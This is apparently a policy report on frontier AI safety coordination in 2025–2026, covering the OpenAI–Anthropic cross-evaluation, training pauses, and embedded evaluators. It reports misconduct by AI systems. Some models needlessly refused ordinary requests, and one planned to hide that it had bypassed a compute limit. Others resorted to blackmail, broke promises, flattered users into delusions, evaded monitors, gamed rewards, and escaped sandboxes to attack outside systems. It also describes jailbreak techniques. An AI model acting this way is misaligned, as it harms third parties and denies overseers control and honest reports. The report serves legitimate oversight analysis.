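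These arrangements remain voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order creates no licensing or clearance requirement (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised a framework for testing hacking abilities in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory and generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deploying a model.

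Britain's access to new models has depended on American policy. Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, and said that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

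The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The same month, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Outsiders can see less of the American results. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the AP story reposted on Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

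The loss of published results limits how much the institutes can help developers coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is easier to sustain when companies learn quickly how far their rivals have progressed. An institute that tests most of the leading models could supply some of that information, but only if it shares its findings outside the government. Otherwise, although OpenAI and Anthropic submit to the same tests, OpenAI would learn nothing from them about Anthropic's unreleased models.

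### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both used the public API, which paying developers use to access the models, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not block the tests. The companies exchanged results before publishing separate reports on 27 August.

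OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. The exercise fully meets the ladder's requirement for testing each other's models because both reports specify the models, the tests and the access testers had.

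| Tester | Test | Size | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| OpenAI | Scheming | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | Opus 4 with reasoning, o4-mini |
| Anthropic | Misuse | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Encouraging delusions | The same conversations | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
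| Anthropic | Open-ended search for bad behaviour | 50 investigations of each model | OpenAI's models, by a modest margin |

### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude did best on tests of the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among a model's built-in rules, the instructions of the business that deploys it, and the user's requests. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When users tried to talk the model out of its instructions over longer conversations, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and beat the other models by a wider margin.

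In the jailbreak tests, Claude was most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a question about the most effective ways to promote racism when it asked about "the past", while o3 and o4-mini resisted. Claude also scored slightly below those two models overall. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from the automated grader, which often marked a tactful redirection as a failure. The score counted only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a harmless answer that the grader misjudged was likely to be counted.

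The hallucination tests asked factual questions without allowing the models to search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also hallucinated more. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so o3 differed from the Claude models there mainly in how readily it guessed.

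OpenAI designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research. In one scenario, a model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and the test recorded whether it broke the promise. The best overall results came from o3 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off. Average rates stayed below 25 per cent for all the models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

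Such averages can hide large differences between scenarios. A model that schemed in every run of one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7 per cent, the same as a model that schemed in one of every 13 runs in each scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, rarely schemed or schemed less than half the time.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

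In Anthropic's tests, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help without refusing played the user in long simulated conversations. Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. When their instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and attacks on sporting events or dams, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often cooperated less fully and needed more elaborate pretexts.

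Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, but o3 also refused needlessly in about 4 per cent of the transcripts, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. o3 looked worse in the open-ended search, where it did no better than the Claude models.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged what looked like psychotic delusions, usually after suggesting that the user seek help. Plaintiffs later blamed GPT-4o for similar harm, which OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests of that model had not covered. A rival's tests can therefore cover dangers that a developer's own release tests leave out, but GPT-4o had been on the market for more than a year by the time of these tests.

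To test for self-preservation, Anthropic used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. In a modified version, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Bowman and colleagues caution that these rates are not comparable with those of the other models. On the standard version, GPT-4.1 behaved about as badly as Anthropic's Sonnet models.

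Anthropic also tested whether models could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Its own models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, though Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its testing software.

### Why the scores are not a ranking

Neither company claimed that its comparison was like-for-like. Both used tests they had built around their own models, which can distort the results in either direction. OpenAI's red-teamers had found many of their attacks by probing OpenAI's models, and most of the scheming scenarios targeted its smaller reasoning models, so these tests may miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Anthropic likewise built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind.

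Anthropic's software had the opposite bias, because its engineers had optimised it for Claude. It passed tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the software.

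Some findings are more credible because they went against the tester's commercial interest. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude did best on tests of the instruction hierarchy. Both companies also found that o3 generally performed well and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, although they used different tests.

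The exercise gives little evidence of how well either company protects its products, because both had relaxed some external filters. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards it did not test might stop much of the misuse it found. OpenAI's framework lets it lower a safeguard only after confirming that a rival lacks a comparable one, and these results could not have shown whether a rival had one.

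A developer that tests a rival's model as a customer can also lose access in a commercial dispute unrelated to the tests. In August 2025, the month the joint reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service. The joint tests had finished in early July.

### Whether the exercise changed a product or happened again

Both companies said their newer models had improved. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in early August 2025, was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company attributed any specific change in a model to the other's findings. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched work it was already doing, and GPT-5 launched only about a month after the tests. The effect on testing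 was clearer, since Anthropic said the exercise had helped it find ways to improve its evaluations.

The companies also differed on whether the format was worth the effort. OpenAI found the evaluations fairly straightforward to run and thought more standardised tools would make the next round easier. Anthropic said close coordination took substantial logistical work, and it expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could use them.

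As of early December 2026, no repeat of the exercise is publicly known, nor is a version that included Google or another developer. OpenAI and Anthropic did discuss a second round. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described a proposed legally binding agreement. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. That promise may have been partly meant to prevent copying.

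*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed the deal to test each other's models earlier in the year, and that it excluded unreleased models. Rai described the negotiations as continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage. Neither account describes a completed agreement.

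Even if the companies had signed the deal, it would not have provided a check before release. A rival's warning can still lead to a fix after launch, but by then users already have the model and the developer has less reason to wait. Musk's July 2026 proposal would have given competitors early access so that they could check models before release. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), but no published cross-evaluation is known to have resulted.

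### Public tests and joint papers

An outside group can avoid some of the problems of 2025 by running the same tests on every developer's models, as the startup Gray Swan does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker measures, among other things, reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it has also developed 12 tests with Nvidia. These comparisons need no contract between rivals, but Gray Swan can't require a company to act on them.

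Staff of rival developers also write research papers together. In 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper arguing that monitoring models' chain-of-thought reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect scheming.

In the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, o3 usually stated its plan explicitly when it intended to deceive. Opus 4 seemed to avoid words associated with lying even when it misled someone. In one scenario, it had bypassed a fixed limit on computing power, and when challenged it planned an explanation that would avoid "directly admitting" this. A monitor that looked for open statements of intent would therefore have detected o3's deception more easily than Opus 4's.

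Rivals can't always check each other's models this way. OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report, but Anthropic had to leave out every test that needed access to a model's private reasoning. A joint paper does not commit its authors' employers to show rivals their models' reasoning, or to keep it readable in future models.

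## Withheld models, incidents and one-company pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each withheld models or stopped training on their own initiative, often after models being tested had gained access to computers outside the test. No developer is known to have delayed a model because of what a rival found in it.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but the public couldn't use one until June. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners had access, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release gives defenders a chance to fix such flaws before attackers have the same tool.

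On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one underlying model, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), and Fable has extra filters that block high-risk requests about hacking and biology. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group got into the earlier restricted preview on its first day.

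Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting to release Mythos. He was answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI and listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Nobody can observe how far ahead Anthropic would be if it had released Mythos in February. Demand already exceeded the company's compute, so it might have struggled to serve the model to everyone.

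Withholding the model was still the easiest restraint of the year to verify, because customers could see that they couldn't buy it. But the advantage it protected didn't last long. In October, about eight months after the first Mythos-class model, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had kept that first model from the public for four of those months.

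### Tests that reached outside systems

In mid-July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* describes a single agent. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out.

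Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that Anthropic had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for these tests, and that in one case a third party's test environment was misconfigured. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, the number of models involved had risen to four. One of them had gained administrator access to an outside system and changed its settings.

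The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests. In late July it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent), and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These rates can't be applied to ordinary customers, who use models with their safeguards on. They are more relevant to developers, who regularly test powerful models without those safeguards.

The companies seem to have learned little from one another before the summer. Several of the year's cases involved the same outside testing partner, so knowing about a flaw that one company found might have helped another. Google's case occurred in May but became public only in September. A warning in May would have come too late for Anthropic's earliest incidents but two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Google may have warned its rivals privately, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, but no such warning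 is on the public record.

Public disclosure may have worked better. Anthropic reported its incidents ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records. Disclosure didn't prevent a similar failure at OpenAI in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet.

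### The summer pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework.

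Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the attack, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked individual jobs before letting them resume. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

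Some of the burden continues after the pause. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant expense and delays to its research. It also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and its staff are expected to halt the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company that keeps such monitoring permanently, even when a rival gets ahead, gives up more than one that loses two weeks.

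Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents reported in late July. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some work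 but "neither is stopping".

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun on 20 September. It was shorter than the August pause but covered more of the company's work.

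During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways to escape and reach the internet, using previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's setup. OpenAI fixed these before training resumed. It said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors.

The exercise also helped outsiders. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Rivals that use Brotli could then install the fix without any agreement with OpenAI. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

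Two outside evaluators, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, examined part of the work in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes.

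OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September relayed by Reuters. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November and so stayed at the frontier. The safety testing appears to have worked as intended, but outsiders would need the results for both versions to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

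### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay, of at least six weeks, was the company's longest training delay and the one it linked least to any incident. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

Alongside the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. A Reuters story in The Standard of Hong Kong reports that the company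 delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, it is holding these back until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which he acknowledged would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

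In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect. He calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, a figure he considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep improving its methods while it waits and use them when the run begins. His estimate depends on an uncertain model of how AI research speeds up, but it shows why a delay can be expensive for the company and still give society little extra time.

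Under the other new measure, each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The company may use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety research. The wait gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Amodei describes the measure as an experiment.

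If Anthropic finished such a model every ten weeks, its capability researchers would have to do without the newest model for a fifth of the time. They could still use the previous one, so the slowdown would depend on how much better the new model is at research. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. He estimates that if Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

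### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check which jobs used a new model in its first two weeks.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that the delay might just be part of Anthropic's normal training cycle. The company might have just finished pretraining other models and need its chips for their later training stages anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would have good reason to expose such a public claim if it were false.

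Some evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. The prospectus doesn't establish how much time Anthropic lost or whether safety was the only reason. In it, Anthropic described the delay as protection against theft of the model's weights, while in the essay a month later it also gave alignment as a reason.

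Critics are also suspicious of the timing. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors shortly before it listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei presented it to the public 11 days after the listing, which had raised $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches argues that the same fact served first as a risk warning and then as proof of leadership on safety, but admits it can't show that anyone planned this. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

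Anthropic's stated reason is that it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. According to Exame, Amodei promised at the listing to take the time needed to keep the models safe and said the company would not give in to commercial or political pressure. The timing is weak evidence against him, because Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to a launch or a fundraising round. The lack of verification is a better objection. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators who could confirm the dates and inspect the records of the 14-day wait, but none is publicly known to have done so.

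### What rivals released, and whether anyone followed

Neither company's customers had to wait long for something new. The table gives notable models that came out during each restraint or within a week of its end:

| What the company held back | When | When it became public | Its own releases | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | February to 9 June | April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta's Muse Spark (8 April) |
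| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, including its largest run | Two weeks in the summer; the largest run until 28 August | 18 August | GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers (3 September) | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Several weeks in July and August | 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra |
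| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | About 25 September | GPT-6 Sol (22 September) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January | 26 October | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

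On 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker. Ten days earlier, the heads of both companies had called for a slower pace. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

These launches are consistent with sincere pauses, because a training pause affects products months later. A model on sale in September had usually finished most of its training before the summer. A fairer test is whether the next generation arrived later than it would have without the pauses, which nobody outside the companies can yet tell. Both companies were also reported in November to have unreleased models far more capable than their products. If so, they are holding back more than the public can see, but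 they could also use those models to reduce the commercial effect of a training delay.

No developer clearly matched another's pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training at about the same time in the summer, but each attributed its pause to incidents involving its own models, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Public announcements could hardly have prompted them to coordinate, because OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after resuming that training, and Anthropic disclosed its halt several weeks after it began. OpenAI's September pause became public while it was under way, but Anthropic had already released its new model by then, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before OpenAI resumed training.

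Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so the delay is poor evidence that Meta was following other companies.

Companies copied one another's practice of restricting early access to new models, or arrived at it independently. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in the spring, OpenAI released Astra to selected customers first in September, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Restricting access lets a company earn money from a dangerous model and learn from its use while it works on the safeguards. It therefore costs less than a training pause, which may be why the practice spread and pauses did not.

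Anthropic's pretraining delay gave rivals the most time to respond, because they could read about it in the prospectus before November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the last of four Gemini 4 models in about a month, on 18 November. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but the proposal included no threshold or timetable. By early December, no rival was publicly known to have delayed a training run in response.

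## Joint pacing, embedded evaluators and common standards, June–December 2026

Each delay in 2026 was one company's own decision, but over the same months developers, their employees and the White House made plans for companies to slow down together or accept common checks. Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same promise to admit outside evaluators, and both have started to carry it out, but on very different terms.

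| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What its authors took on themselves | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic: an option to pause | A pause, if every rival pauses too | Condition not met |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier companies: coordination to pace automated research | Nothing that binds their employers | A call only |
| 12 September | Amodei: three steps towards pacing | Embedded evaluators, which Altman matched | Begun at both companies |
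| September | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: a standards body | Nothing yet | Launch hoped for by early 2027 |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary controls and outside checks | Signed; OpenAI has linked its assessments to it |
| 30 November | Amodei: five principles for a law | A delayed training run and a 14-day wait | Own steps announced; law only proposed |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman: shared limits on superintelligence | Publication of a measure of progress | Some figures published; limits only proposed |

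### From a pause for everyone to a first step for one

In June Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the company's pledge as conditional on every rival doing the same, and predicts that Anthropic will never have to keep it because at least one rival will refuse.

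Such a condition protects a careful company from falling behind its competitors, but it gives each of them a veto. If seven developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven would agree would be only 21 per cent.

A few days after Anthropic's call, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The proposal did not require OpenAI to slow down before such an organisation existed. In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, which The Decoder found hard to reconcile with the proposal.

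The employees who signed the 28 July statement asked for coordination they had no power to arrange. Amodei linked to the statement on 12 September when he adopted "pacing the frontier" as his own goal. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

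Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models. He believes researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

Only the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, committed Anthropic to anything. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires cooperation from other companies, and the third requires cooperation from foreign governments.

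Altman matched the first step the same day. In a longer statement that month, he said companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting this work, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He argued that older safety frameworks focused on the release of finished models and paid too little attention to their development. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. This practice is more specific than anything in his pledge, but a company that writes and approves its own safety case can still be too lenient.

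### The two essays of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Both wanted companies to show that their safeguards had improved before crossing certain capability thresholds, but disagreed about who should decide.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A federal law | Standards shared by the laboratories |
| When restraint applies | When a company starts to train, use or release a frontier model without adequate safety | When models approach an agreed capability threshold |
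| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed outsiders and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens to a company that fails | The authorities can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |
| Wait before a new model helps to build its successor | 60 to 90 days at first | Not among the two principles |

Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. He also wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he argues that obeying it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

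The waiting period is the clearest case where Amodei thinks the law should be stricter than his own company's practice. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and the law he proposes would start at more than four times that. The difference makes sense if a company can accept a long wait only when its rivals have to wait too. It also means that Anthropic has not yet faced the delays that the rule it recommends would impose.

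Mowshowitz supports the requirement for risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write it in a way that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Independent auditors could help, but someone would still have to decide what a good assessment contains.

OpenAI's essay proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it asked other leading developers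 to make the same commitment.

OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of progress and uses it alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Comparing perplexity between companies is difficult, partly because their models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, while another keeps the word whole and gives it a probability of one in sixteen. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a text and measuring how well each model predicts it per character.

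Pachocki, who had suggested the measure on 22 November, conceded that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. But publishing commercially sensitive figures gives rivals some information about OpenAI's progress, which most of the year's joint statements did not. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

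### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Both companies' promises to admit evaluators were short, so the contracts that followed are a better test of whether the promises matched.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. When there is a strong reason to share such details, Anthropic will generally try to do so after internal approval.

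METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These rights took some negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, but Anthropic later became more open.

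Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

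Evaluators' funding is a separate problem. METR says in *Featured Research*, on its own site, that it accepts no payment for this kind of work, though developers have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test models and examine whether they behave as intended. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

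That arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement, reported by Clubic, that evaluators have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that cover their own costs avoid the conflict, but they need funders, and a small group can inspect only so many companies.

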